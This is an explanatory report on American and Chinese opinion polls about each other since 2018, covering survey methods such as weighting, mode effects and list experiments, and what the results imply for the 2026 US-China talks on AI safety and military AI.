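# Trust between the United States and China in opinion polls, and what it means for an AI agreement

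## The surveys, and US-China relations since 2018

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies and its most capable AI developers. Since 2018 their governments have fought over tariffs, computer chips, the origins of a pandemic and the status of Taiwan, and pollsters have tracked public opinion in both countries. American firms have polled the US public about China since the late 1970s. Polling of the Chinese public about the United States began later, is less common and is harder to check. Commentators often cite these polls to argue that two publics this suspicious of each other leave their leaders little room to agree on controlling AI. Judging that claim requires knowing what the polls measure, and most measure trust only indirectly.

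### What trust means between states

Trust between countries is the expectation that the other country means no serious harm and will keep its agreements. A person can hold one of these expectations without the other. An American might think that Beijing bears the United States no ill will but drops its promises when they become inconvenient, or that Beijing is an adversary but will fully comply with a treaty that suits it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in the 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, treats trust as the belief that the other side prefers returning cooperation to exploiting it. Trust in this sense comes in degrees, like a probability.

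Liking a country is different from trusting it. Favorability, the most common measure in these polls, is the share of respondents who say they have a favorable or unfavorable opinion of a country. Their answers may reflect its government, people, products or recent news. A sense of threat is a judgment about how much damage the other country could do and how likely it is to try, so it depends on power as well as intentions. An American can completely distrust a small hostile state without fearing it much. Wanting to cooperate is a preference about what one's own government should do, and it depends heavily on what would happen without cooperation.

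An American survey respondent could dislike China, think its growing power is a grave danger to the United States, and doubt that its leaders keep their word. She could also, without contradiction, want an agreement with Beijing because she thinks an unrestrained AI race could end in disaster. Her answers to most of the standard questions would place her among those hostile to China, even though she would support an AI agreement if asked about one.

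Low trust or favorability in a poll does not determine which agreements a person would accept, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that, compared with having no agreement, Ruth gains 10 points from an agreement that China keeps and loses 30 points from one on which China secretly cheats. If *p* is the chance that China complies, she gains on average only when 10*p* is greater than 30(1 − *p*), so *p* has to exceed 75 percent. If inspections catch cheating early and cut the loss to 5 points, the threshold falls to one in three. If Ruth puts the chance of compliance at 40 percent, she should reject the unverified agreement and accept the inspected one, even though her trust in China is the same in both cases. Fear of an unrestrained race can also make her more willing to accept an agreement, because the worse the race looks to her, the more an agreement is worth.

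### The main survey series

Four organizations supply most of the American figures. Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan research institute in Washington, and Gallup is the oldest of the well-known US polling firms. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs is a think tank that specializes in public opinion on foreign policy. YouGov is a commercial pollster that uses an opt-in panel of people who volunteered to take surveys online. The other three use probability samples, which draw people at random from a known population.

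Far fewer polls cover public opinion in China. Pew last polled there in 2016. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, surveys Chinese views of international security. China Pulse is a polling project of the Carter Center, the Atlanta nonprofit that former president Jimmy Carter founded.

| Series | Whom it samples | Since | Main question about the other country |
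|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | US adults, probability sample | 2005 | Very or somewhat favorable, or somewhat or very unfavorable, opinion of China |
| Gallup | US adults, probability sample | 1979 | Overall opinion of China, favorable or unfavorable |
| Chicago Council | US adults, probability sample | 1978 | Feeling thermometer: a rating of China from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) |
| YouGov | US adults, opt-in online panel | About 2017 | Whether China is an ally, friendly, unfriendly or an enemy |
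| CISS | Adults in mainland China, online | 2022 | How favorably respondents see the United States and other powers |
| China Pulse | Adults in mainland China, online | Mid-2020s | Views of the United States and of China's own foreign policy |

Where a survey is older than its question about the other country, the date given is when that question was first asked. Several of these organizations also ask questions beyond their main one. Pew asks whether China is an enemy, a competitor or a partner of the United States, and the Chicago Council asks whether China's rise as a world power is a critical threat. These questions come closer to measuring trust than favorability questions do, because they touch on intentions, but they don't cover whether the other side keeps its agreements, which is half of the definition of trust.

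### Events that could have moved opinion

- July 2018: the first Trump administration imposed tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods, and China retaliated the same day. A "phase one" deal in January 2020 halted the escalation but left most of the tariffs in place.
- Early 2020: COVID-19, which doctors had first identified in Wuhan, spread around the world. Trump blamed China for it, while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army had brought the virus to Wuhan. That July each government closed one of the other's consulates.
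- October 2022: the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Washington has revised the controls repeatedly since.
- February 2023: a US fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Washington called it a spy balloon; Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing.
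- April to October 2025: US tariffs on Chinese goods climbed to 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods to 125 percent. The two sides cut them sharply in May, and Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a year-long truce in South Korea on October 30.
- May 2026: Trump visited Beijing.
- September 2026: Xi made a state visit to Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

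Trump and Xi then met a third time, on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the year's earlier meetings had produced new bodies for trade and investment, a plan to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, and an extension of the truce to January 10, 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

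Matching these dates to changes in a poll requires caution. Gallup interviewed people in February 2023, the month of the balloon, and Pew began interviewing some weeks later, so the two could have captured different stages of the same reaction. Surveys from before May 2026 cannot reflect the summits. American and Chinese newspapers also gave their readers quite different accounts of the balloon and of where the virus came from, so the two publics were not reacting to the same information.

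### What the two governments have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November President Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The present round of diplomacy began with Trump's trip to Beijing. On May 19, 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua. The brief announcement gave no date or agenda for the talks.

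The first session came four months later, as part of the trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20 for talks that focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. So the officials who negotiate tariffs have also led the AI talks, at least in public.

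Xi's state visit later that week made the arrangement more formal. The governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both announcements. The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue" with its next exchange "in" November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all artificial intelligence, so the title does not limit the talks to machines more capable than people. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial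 intelligence" throughout.

The incident channel would let either government warn the other quickly when something goes seriously wrong with one of its AI models. Some have likened it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement said who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what a government should do on receiving an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Even a warning system needs a modest amount of trust, because the government receiving an alert has to believe it.

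Both governments had signaled what they wanted from the November round. Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a Chinese list in a post titled *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It cited people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been short in September and that specifics would have to wait for November. The post proposed grading AI risks on a common scale, so that both sides would mean the same thing by a "major" risk. It also called for a larger voice for other countries and for rules on which incidents to report, how fast and with what information. It wanted consequences for failing to report,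 which would go well beyond an exchange of views.

It is unclear whether officials held that round. The governments had set no separate date for it by November 17. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi discussed AI there, so Washington may regard the summit as the promised exchange. But on November 24, five days after the leaders met, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as set for November. The article is an opinion piece in a Chinese business publication on what the dialogue should take up next. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session, or published any text from one, by the start of December.

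The Shenzhen summit produced statements but no document. Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and that the two leaders had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent went further the next day, saying first that the leaders agreed on human involvement in "any" military decision that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The second commitment is narrower and would leave a great deal of military AI untouched. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's security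 risks and keep the technology under human control, which is broader and vaguer than either of Bessent's versions. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

None of these steps limits what either country may build. A binding limit would require both governments to keep something inspectors can measure, such as the computing power used to train a model, below a set level. It would also need a way to detect violations and an agreed response to them. The United States and China have no such agreement on AI, and Trump's public position suggests he would oppose one. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States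 opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent.

The distinction matters for what we can infer from the polls about an AI agreement. If Beijing fails to send an alert, Washington is not much worse off than it would be with no channel. But the United States could fall behind in a technology that both governments treat as central to their power if Beijing secretly breaks a limit on development while Washington keeps to it. Ruth could support the channel while barely trusting China, but her support for a limit would depend on the inspections. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, thinks cooperation might start with exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust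 between the governments could delay progress.

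## How surveys measure trust between countries, and where they go wrong

### From one answer to a published share

Suppose that Ruth, the imaginary American weighing an AI agreement, belongs to the American Trends Panel, a group of adults who regularly take Pew's surveys. Pew drew her address at random from a Postal Service list and mailed her household a letter and a small payment. It asked for the adult with the next birthday, so that the most eager person in the household could not volunteer instead. On January 21, 2026, Pew emailed her a link to a survey. One question was whether, on balance, she thought of China as a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States, and she chose "enemy."

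Ruth's answer may count for more or less than one person's, because Pew gives each respondent a weight. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the weight starts from that person's chance of joining the panel. Pew then adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on age, education, race, religion, party, internet use, 2024 vote and other traits. If the sample has too few people like Ruth, her weight goes up. The "enemy" share is the total weight of those who chose "enemy" divided by the total weight of all respondents, rounded to a whole percent.

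Rounding alone can change a published figure by a point. In spring 2026, 41 percent of Americans had a somewhat unfavorable opinion of China and 29 percent had a very unfavorable one, but Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) gives the total as 71 percent. This is because Pew has calculated totals from the unrounded numbers since 2024, instead of adding the rounded ones as it did before.

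Weighting corrects only for differences that pollsters can measure, and Pew's low response rate leaves a lot of room for others. About 12 percent of the people Pew approached answered its recruitment surveys, 74 percent of those agreed to join the panel, and 40 percent of those who joined were still active in January. Of these, 92 percent answered an earlier survey required for the January sample, and 92 percent of the people Pew then invited answered the January survey. Multiplying these rates gives an overall response rate of 3 percent. If people who stay on a panel for years follow world affairs more closely than their neighbors, and think differently about China as a result, weighting will not fully remove the difference.

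For a poll in January 2026, YouGov chose volunteers from its opt-in panel to resemble adult US citizens, then weighted them by demographics, past vote and party. Nobody knows the chance that a given American joins such a panel, so the poll's accuracy depends almost entirely on these adjustments. Opt-in panels also attract people who click through surveys for the reward. In a 2022 Pew test, 12 percent of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Random clicking inflates rare answers most. If 6 percent of a sample picked one of Pew's three labels for China at random, they would add 2 points to "partner," an answer that only about a tenth of Americans give. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, by Pew's president (Dimock 2026), lists fake respondents and synthetic AI surveys among the current threats to polling.

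### How large a change has to be

Even a perfect random sample would differ somewhat from the whole population. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, it is

SE = √( *d* · *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

where *d* is the design effect, the factor by which the sampling plan and the weights increase the variance compared with a simple random sample of the same size. If half the respondents have a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, *d* is 1.25, and 1,000 interviews carry only as much information as 800 equally weighted ones.

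Pew publishes margins of error rather than design effects, but we can calculate the design effect, *d*, from the margin and the sample size. The margin is 1.96 standard errors for a share of 50 percent, which gives a 95 percent confidence range. The January 2026 survey had 8,512 respondents and a margin of 1.4 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 1.06 points, so *d* is about (1.4 / 1.06)², or 1.74. Pew Research Center's *Negative Views of China Have Softened Slightly Among Americans* reports 3,605 respondents and a margin of 1.9 points for the spring 2025 survey, which gives a *d* of about 1.36. January's is probably higher because Pew invited all eligible panelists who were under 30 or Asian American, then had to weight them down.

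The "enemy" share was 33 percent in spring 2025 and 28 percent in January 2026. The formula gives:

- Spring 2025: √(1.36 × 0.33 × 0.67 / 3,605) = 0.91 points
- January 2026: √(1.74 × 0.28 × 0.72 / 8,512) = 0.64 points

The standard error of the difference between two independent surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 1.1 points here. The fall of 5 points is therefore about four and a half standard errors, with a 95 percent range of roughly 3 to 7 points. The January questionnaire came in two forms, each given to half the sample. Even if only one half had answered this question, the standard error of the difference would be 1.3 points and the fall would still be clear. Some panelists probably answered both surveys, which would tend to make the true error a little smaller than the formula gives.

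So sampling error almost certainly does not explain the fall, but the fall may not reflect a lasting change in attitude. In Pew Research Center's polls, the same "enemy" share fell much more in a few months, from 35 percent in January 2022 to 25 percent that spring, then rose to 38 percent by the next spring. Russia invaded Ukraine between the first two polls, which may have changed which country Americans thought of when they heard the word "enemy."

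A large survey may also put a question to only some of its respondents, which widens the margin of error. *Americans' views of China have warmed in recent years* (Clancy, 2026) drew on a September survey of 5,193 adults, but only 1,168 of them rated China on the feeling thermometer. Pew showed each person a random four of 18 countries, as *How Do Americans Feel About G20 Countries?* (Hernandez Ramones, 2026) explains. If both "enemy" surveys had been this small, the margin on the difference would have been 4.6 points, assuming a design effect of 1.5, which is between those of the other two surveys. The 5-point fall would only just have exceeded that margin. Under the same assumption, a single share from the September thermometer question has a margin of about 5 points for Republicans or Democrats alone.

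### Why phone and online results do not join up

Pew asked the "enemy" question by phone in summer 2020 and online in spring 2021. By phone, 26 percent of Americans called China an enemy and 16 percent called it a partner. Online, the figures were 34 and 9 percent. The 8-point rise in "enemy" answers could reflect a change in opinion, the switch from phone to online, or both, and we can't tell from these two surveys how much each contributed.

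Favorability shows how far wrong the reading could be, because Pew measured it both ways in spring 2020:

| Survey | Favorable | Unfavorable | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, spring 2020 | 27% | 66% | 7% |
| Online, March 2020 | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Online, spring 2021 | 21% | 77% | 3% |

Comparing the 2020 phone result with the 2021 online result would show a 6-point drop in favorable views. The two online surveys show a 2-point rise, which is too small to mean much. The apparent decline would come entirely from the change of method.

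This gap is a mode effect. Many people soften a harsh opinion when telling it to a stranger, and a phone interviewer will usually accept "I don't know," which online forms often do not display. The samples differed too, since the phone surveys did not use the panel. Pew Research Center prints the phone results in separate tables and advises caution in comparing them with the online ones, so charting both as a single line from 2005 to 2026 goes against its advice.

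Pew's panel has changed only slightly. Pew ran it fully online from October 2016 to June 2024 and now interviews a few members by phone (Pew Research Center, 2026). In January 2026, 240 of the 8,512 respondents were interviewed this way. Even if phone interviews had made them 10 percentage points less likely to call China an enemy, the national figure would have fallen by only about 0.3 points.

### What each question captures

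Americans' answers about China in 2026 sounded very different depending on the question. Pew's thermometer figures below come from *皮尤调查：美国民众对华观感回暖，年轻人更正面* (2026), an account of the September survey by the Chinese news site Guancha. The policy figure comes from Kafura's *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (2026), which reports on the Chicago Council's polling.

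| Question | Answers in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of China | 27% favorable, 71% unfavorable | Pew Research Center, spring |
| Thermometer, 0 to 100 | Average 37; 54% cold, 27% neutral, 19% warm | Guancha, September |
| Partner, competitor or enemy | 10% partner, 60% competitor, 28% enemy | Pew Research Center, January |
| Confidence in Xi to do the right thing in world affairs | 17% confident, 71% not, 11% had never heard of him | Pew Research Center, spring |
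| Preferred US policy | More than half for cooperation and engagement | Kafura, September |

Surveys can accurately report both that seven in ten Americans dislike China and that fewer than three in ten see it as an enemy, because the questions measure different things. The favorability question records only whether someone's view of China is favorable or unfavorable. The feeling thermometer also measures how strongly they feel, so it can detect a Republican's move from 0 to 20 even if that person still dislikes China. But people use the scale differently, and one person's 30 may be another's 45. Answers to threat questions also depend on how powerful people think China is, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean trust.

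The question on Xi comes closest to measuring trust directly, since it concerns how someone will behave. But "the right thing" could mean honoring a treaty, leaving Taiwan alone or lowering tariffs, and a respondent could expect Xi to do the wrong thing on Taiwan and tariffs but still keep any agreement he signs. A direct question would ask whether China will keep its agreements. It would work better if it named a particular agreement. It would also help to ask the same question about a third country, because some people trust no foreign government and would answer no for any country.

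Much of the difference between these results comes from whether the question offers a middle option. Pew's favorability question doesn't, so people with no strong view have to pick a side or skip the question. On the thermometer they can choose 50, and about a quarter of Americans did. That probably explains a good part of the gap between 71 percent unfavorable and 54 percent cold, although the surveys were months apart and a summit took place between them. Pew's "enemy" question also has a middle option, "competitor." YouGov's labels run from ally to enemy without it, so the two "enemy" shares should not be compared directly.

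The Tsinghua center CISS changed its answer options partway through its survey series, adding "neutral" and "don't know" to some questions in *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). In that year's survey, 49 percent of Chinese respondents thought the world was safe, 33 percent were neutral and 18 percent thought it unsafe. Without the neutral group, the same answers become 73 percent safe and 27 percent unsafe. CISS rescaled its data along these lines to compare 2025 with earlier years. Rescaling assumes that the neutral group, if forced to choose, would have split the same way as everyone else, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

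Letting respondents say they don't know who a leader is has a similar effect. In 2023 Pew added the option "never heard of this person" to its question about confidence in Xi, and 13 percent chose it. The share with confidence in him fell to 8 percent, from 16 percent in 2022. Part of that drop probably came from people who would otherwise have guessed.

### Polling inside China

Under rules from 2004, foreign organizations that poll in China have to work through licensed Chinese firms, and surveys on social questions need official approval in advance. Laws on data security and personal information in 2021, and a broader counter-espionage law in 2023, made the work riskier for those firms. They could lose their licenses, so they have good reason to refuse questions about Xi or the Communist Party. Pew Research Center has not polled in mainland China since 2016, and its *Views of China and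 Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026) has no mainland sample.

China Pulse, reported in *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026), used a Chinese survey company's panel for a pilot of 1,428 people in summer 2025 and a full survey of 2,506 that ended on January 1, 2026. Quotas matched the sample to the population on traits including age, gender and region. CISS set quotas for gender, age, region and urban or rural residence in its online sample of 2,000. Neither reports a quota for education, although people who join online panels in China tend to be better educated and more urban than the country as a whole. The standard error formula can be applied to these samples, but it leaves out error caused by differences between people who join the panels and those who don't.

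To illustrate the size of that error, suppose graduates rate the United States at 40 on the thermometer and everyone else rates it at 32. If graduates make up 15 percent of adults, the true average is about 33. If they make up half the panel, the survey average is 36, and quotas for age and region may do little to correct it. Zeller and colleagues found that ratings of the United States rose with education, and that people earning at least 200,000 yuan a year rated it at 40, against 34 for those earning less. A panel with too many prosperous graduates will therefore make the Chinese public look friendlier to the United States than it is. The skew matters less for measuring changes over time, provided the panel's make-up stays the same.

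Their threat question asked respondents how far they agreed that the United States threatens China's national security. In the full survey, 73 percent agreed, up from 61 percent in the pilot. Survey researchers have long known that some people agree with almost any statement, so a question offering "threat" and "no threat" as equal choices might well produce a lower figure. The follow-up questions are also easy to misreport. Among respondents who had already called the United States a threat, 83 percent saw a threat over Taiwan, which is about 61 percent of the whole sample.

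Converting between scales also causes errors. In CISS's 2025 survey, respondents gave the United States an average favorability of 2.38 out of 5, which Zeller and colleagues describe as less than 50 percent. Dividing 2.38 by 5 gives 48 percent, which would be close to neutral. But if the lowest possible score is 1, the midpoint is 3, and 2.38 corresponds to about 35 on a scale from 0 to 100, close to the 34 that China Pulse found a few months later.

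Censorship affects what people know before they answer a poll, and recent news can change their answers. In an experiment by CISS, a single short reading of news reports produced differences of up to 15 points between groups rating the United States out of 100. Respondents who read nothing beforehand gave it 41. Those who read negative reports gave it 35, those who read positive reports gave it 48, and those who read neutral reports gave it 50. Because the party supervises the press in China, a national poll there partly measures the news coverage of the preceding weeks.

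The experiment also makes the rest of the CISS results harder to interpret. In the group that read nothing, 57 percent were unwilling to study, work or live in the United States, yet CISS gives an overall figure of 33 percent, which appears to include everyone who had just read an article. If the four groups were equal in size, only about 25 percent of the readers were unwilling. Readers may also be included in the share who thought relations with the United States had improved, which rose from 8 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2025. If nobody read articles before answering in 2024, the articles may have caused some of that rise.

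### Concealed opinions

People sometimes state a view they think is safe instead of the one they hold, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. In China, respondents may suspect that the survey company can identify them, and so may avoid criticizing the Communist Party. Researchers use list experiments to let people answer without revealing their individual views.

Suppose researchers randomly split 2,000 people into two equal groups. People in the first group see three harmless statements, such as "I own a car," and say how many are true of them, but not which. Their average is 1.40. The second group sees the same three statements plus "I support the Communist Party," and their average is 2.05. Because the random split makes the groups otherwise alike, the difference of 0.65 means that about 65 percent support the party. If 92 percent say they do when asked directly,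 an estimated 27 percent are pretending.

The privacy makes the estimate less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 4 points and a margin of error of about 8. The direct question, put to 1,000 people, has a margin of under 2. The privacy is also incomplete, because anyone who answers "none" to the longer list reveals that they do not support the party. If such people say "one" to be safe, the experiment overstates support. But people may also count less carefully when a list is longer, which would make the experiment understate support. Researchers can check for this by giving the first group a harmless fourth statement.

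*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick in *The China Quarterly*, reports two surveys that used list experiments. When asked directly, more than 90 percent of respondents said they supported the party. The list experiments put support between 50 and 70 percent, which the researchers consider an upper limit because some people may not have trusted the list either. *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), by Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg, found gaps of around 25 points between the two methods on four measures of support for the government. These studies give reason to doubt the answers people give to direct questions about the party.

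Subtracting 25 points from Chinese hostility toward the United States would be a mistake, though, because these experiments concerned the respondents' own government, where the safe answer is always approval. The safe answer about the United States can change. During a tariff fight, when state television is denouncing Washington, it is probably the hostile one, and some respondents may hide a liking for America. After a friendly summit, mild warmth may be just as safe. Concealment could therefore create a trend in the polls even if private opinions stayed the same, because answers would follow the official line.

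Some survey answers suggest that the pressure is weaker on this subject. In the China Pulse survey, 14 percent disagreed that the United States is a threat, and 28 percent wanted Beijing to encourage more Americans to come to work and study. Those answers would be surprising if people thought them dangerous. But we cannot tell from them how many others kept quiet. The CISS experiment is similarly ambiguous. People who read a neutral article may have changed their minds about the United States, or they may have taken the article as a sign that a milder answer was acceptable.

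A list experiment could distinguish between these explanations. The added statement would be "I have a favorable opinion of the United States." If respondents conceal warmth, the list would produce a higher estimate of the share who agree than asking them directly. With about 2,000 respondents in the two list groups, the experiment could detect a gap of 10 points but not 5. Running it during a dispute and again after a summit would show whether private opinion had moved with the public answers.

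## What Americans have thought of China since 2018

In February 2018, 53 percent of Americans had a favorable opinion of China, the highest share in Gallup's polls since early 1989, before the Tiananmen Square massacre. Five years later only 15 percent did, the lowest share Gallup has recorded. By February 2026 the share had risen to 34 percent. Pew and the Chicago Council found a similar fall and partial recovery.

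### Year by year

The Pew columns come from Pew Research Center's *Spring 2026 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026). A dash means the pollster published no comparable figure for that year.

| Year | Pew: favorable | Pew: "enemy" | Gallup: favorable | Gallup: "greatest enemy" | Chicago Council: thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 38% (phone) | – | 53% | 11% | 45 |
| 2019 | 26% (phone) | – | 41% | 21% | – |
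| 2020 | 19% (27% by phone) | 26% (phone) | 33% | 22% | 32 |
| 2021 | 21% | 34% | 20% | 45% | – |
| 2022 | 16% | 35% in January, 25% in spring | 20% | 49% | 32 |
| 2023 | 14% | 38% | 15% | 50% | – |
| 2024 | 16% | 42% | 20% | 41% | 26 |
| 2025 | 21% | 33% | 29% | – | 35 |
| 2026 | 27% | 28% | 34% | – | 39 |

Gallup's "greatest enemy" series stops in 2024, so it cannot confirm or contradict the later fall in Pew's "enemy" share.

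China has regained between half and about two-thirds of the goodwill it lost among Americans, depending on the measure. Gallup's favorable share fell 38 points and has recovered 19, or half. The Chicago Council's thermometer rating fell 19 degrees and has recovered 13, or about two-thirds. Pew's thermometer shows nearly the same fraction, with an average of 42 in 2018, 28 in 2021 and 37 in September 2026, according to Guancha. Pew's favorability series can't be used to calculate the recovery because its 2018 figure comes from phone interviews.

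Even the highest recent rating, 39 in July 2026, only equals the lowest from 1978 to March 2018. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *American Views of China Remain at Record Lows* gives an average of 44 for that period, with a low of 39 in 2013.

Americans' opinions on China policy have changed more than their feelings toward China. In 2024, 55 percent wanted to limit the growth of China's power and 40 percent preferred friendly cooperation and engagement (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2024). By July 2026, 57 percent preferred cooperation and 40 percent wanted to limit China's power, according to Kafura.

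### How loosely people hold the "enemy" label

The share of Americans who called China an enemy in Pew's polls fell by 10 points in early 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) breaks Pew's figures down by party, counting independents who lean toward a party as members of it. The share fell by the same amount in both parties, from 52 to 42 percent among Republicans and from 22 to 12 percent among Democrats. Most of the people who stopped calling China an enemy seem to have switched to "competitor," which rose from 54 to 62 percent overall.

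The share of Americans with an unfavorable view of China rose from 77 percent in spring 2021 to 82 percent in spring 2022. Beijing had done little to reassure them, since Xi and Vladimir Putin had announced a "no limits" partnership three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The drop most likely happened because the invasion made China look less like an enemy by comparison. It had fully reversed by the next spring, after the Chinese balloon incident.

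Gallup asks people to name the one country they consider the greatest enemy, so China's share can fall without anyone thinking better of China. In 2018, after a year of North Korean missile tests, 51 percent named North Korea and only 11 percent named China. In 2024, China's share fell by 9 points while Iran's rose by 7. In *Americans Still See China as Nation's Top Foe, Russia Second*, Gallup connects Iran's rise to months of news about that country. Over the same year, the share of Americans calling China an enemy in Pew's polls rose from 38 to 42 percent.

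Pew's "enemy" share fell 5 points between spring 2025 and January 2026, half as much as in the earlier fall that reversed within a year. That alone would be weak evidence that views of China were warming, but favorability and both thermometers also improved. The improvement began before the United States and Israel started a war against Iran on February 28, 2026, so the war cannot explain it by distracting people from China. Gallup finished its interviews on February 16 and found the favorable share up 5 points from a year earlier.

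### Republicans and Democrats

Both parties soured on China and both have since warmed to it, but at different times. These are Pew's figures for the recovery:

| | Republicans: favorable | Democrats: favorable | Republicans: "enemy" | Democrats: "enemy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 10% | 18% | 53% | 27% |
| Spring 2024 | 9% | 21% | 59% | 28% |
| Spring 2025 | 16% | 26% | 45% | 22% |
| 2026 (January for "enemy," March for favorable) | 18% | 34% | 44% | 14% |

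The share of Republicans who called China an enemy fell by 14 points in the year to spring 2025, more than twice the drop among Democrats. Over the following year, the Republican share barely moved, and Democrats accounted for nearly all of the overall change.

Gallup's figures, which count independents separately, fit this pattern. Gallup's *Americans' Views of Canada, Great Britain Drop to New Lows* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans with a favorable opinion of China rose from 6 percent in 2023 to 23 percent in 2025, then fell to 18 percent in 2026. The drop could easily be sampling error, since a Gallup poll of about 1,000 people includes only a few hundred Republicans. In 2026, 42 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of independents viewed China favorably.

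Republicans are now divided over China. In July 2026, 61 percent of Republicans told the Chicago Council on Global Affairs that they supported Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement. Among these MAGA Republicans, 63 percent wanted to limit China's power, while 57 percent of other Republicans preferred cooperation and engagement. The Council's *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) found that MAGA Republicans consider the tariffs a success and that other Republicans sharply disagree. Democrats are more united, with 72 percent of liberal Democrats and 64 percent of moderate and conservative ones favoring engagement.

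### Younger and older Americans

In Pew's 2026 polls, 34 percent of adults under 50 had a favorable opinion of China, compared with 19 percent of older adults. Among the older group, 38 percent called China an enemy, compared with 20 percent of the younger group. The age gap also appears within each party, so younger adults' tendency to lean Democratic cannot fully explain it. Among Republicans, 32 percent of those under 50 and 55 percent of those 50 and older called China an enemy. The figures for Democrats were 10 and 18 percent.

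*Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China*, by Jin and Kafura (2026), compares generations using the Chicago Council's polls. The share of baby boomers, born from 1946 to 1964, who called China's rise a critical threat rose from 42 percent in January 2020 to 70 percent in 2023, and was still 62 percent in 2025. In Generation Z, born from 1997 on, the share fell from 50 percent in 2020 to 34 percent in 2025. The 2020 figure for Generation Z is uncertain because its oldest members were then about 23, so a national poll would have included few of them. The boomers' rise is much more certain, and it suggests that the events of those years had a more lasting effect on older people's views.

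The generations' policy preferences diverged later, within a single year. In 2024, between 38 and 42 percent of each generation favored engagement. In 2025, 59 percent of Generation Z and 58 percent of millennials did, compared with 48 percent of each of the two older generations.

### What could explain the changes

American opinion of China began to worsen before the pandemic. Between early 2018 and early 2019, as the trade war began, the share of Americans with a favorable view of China fell by 12 points in both Gallup's polls and Pew's phone polls. The share with confidence in Xi to do the right thing in world affairs barely changed, from 39 to 38 percent, but it fell to 22 percent in spring 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The trade war apparently lowered Americans' opinion of China without much changing their confidence in Xi, and the pandemic then lowered both.

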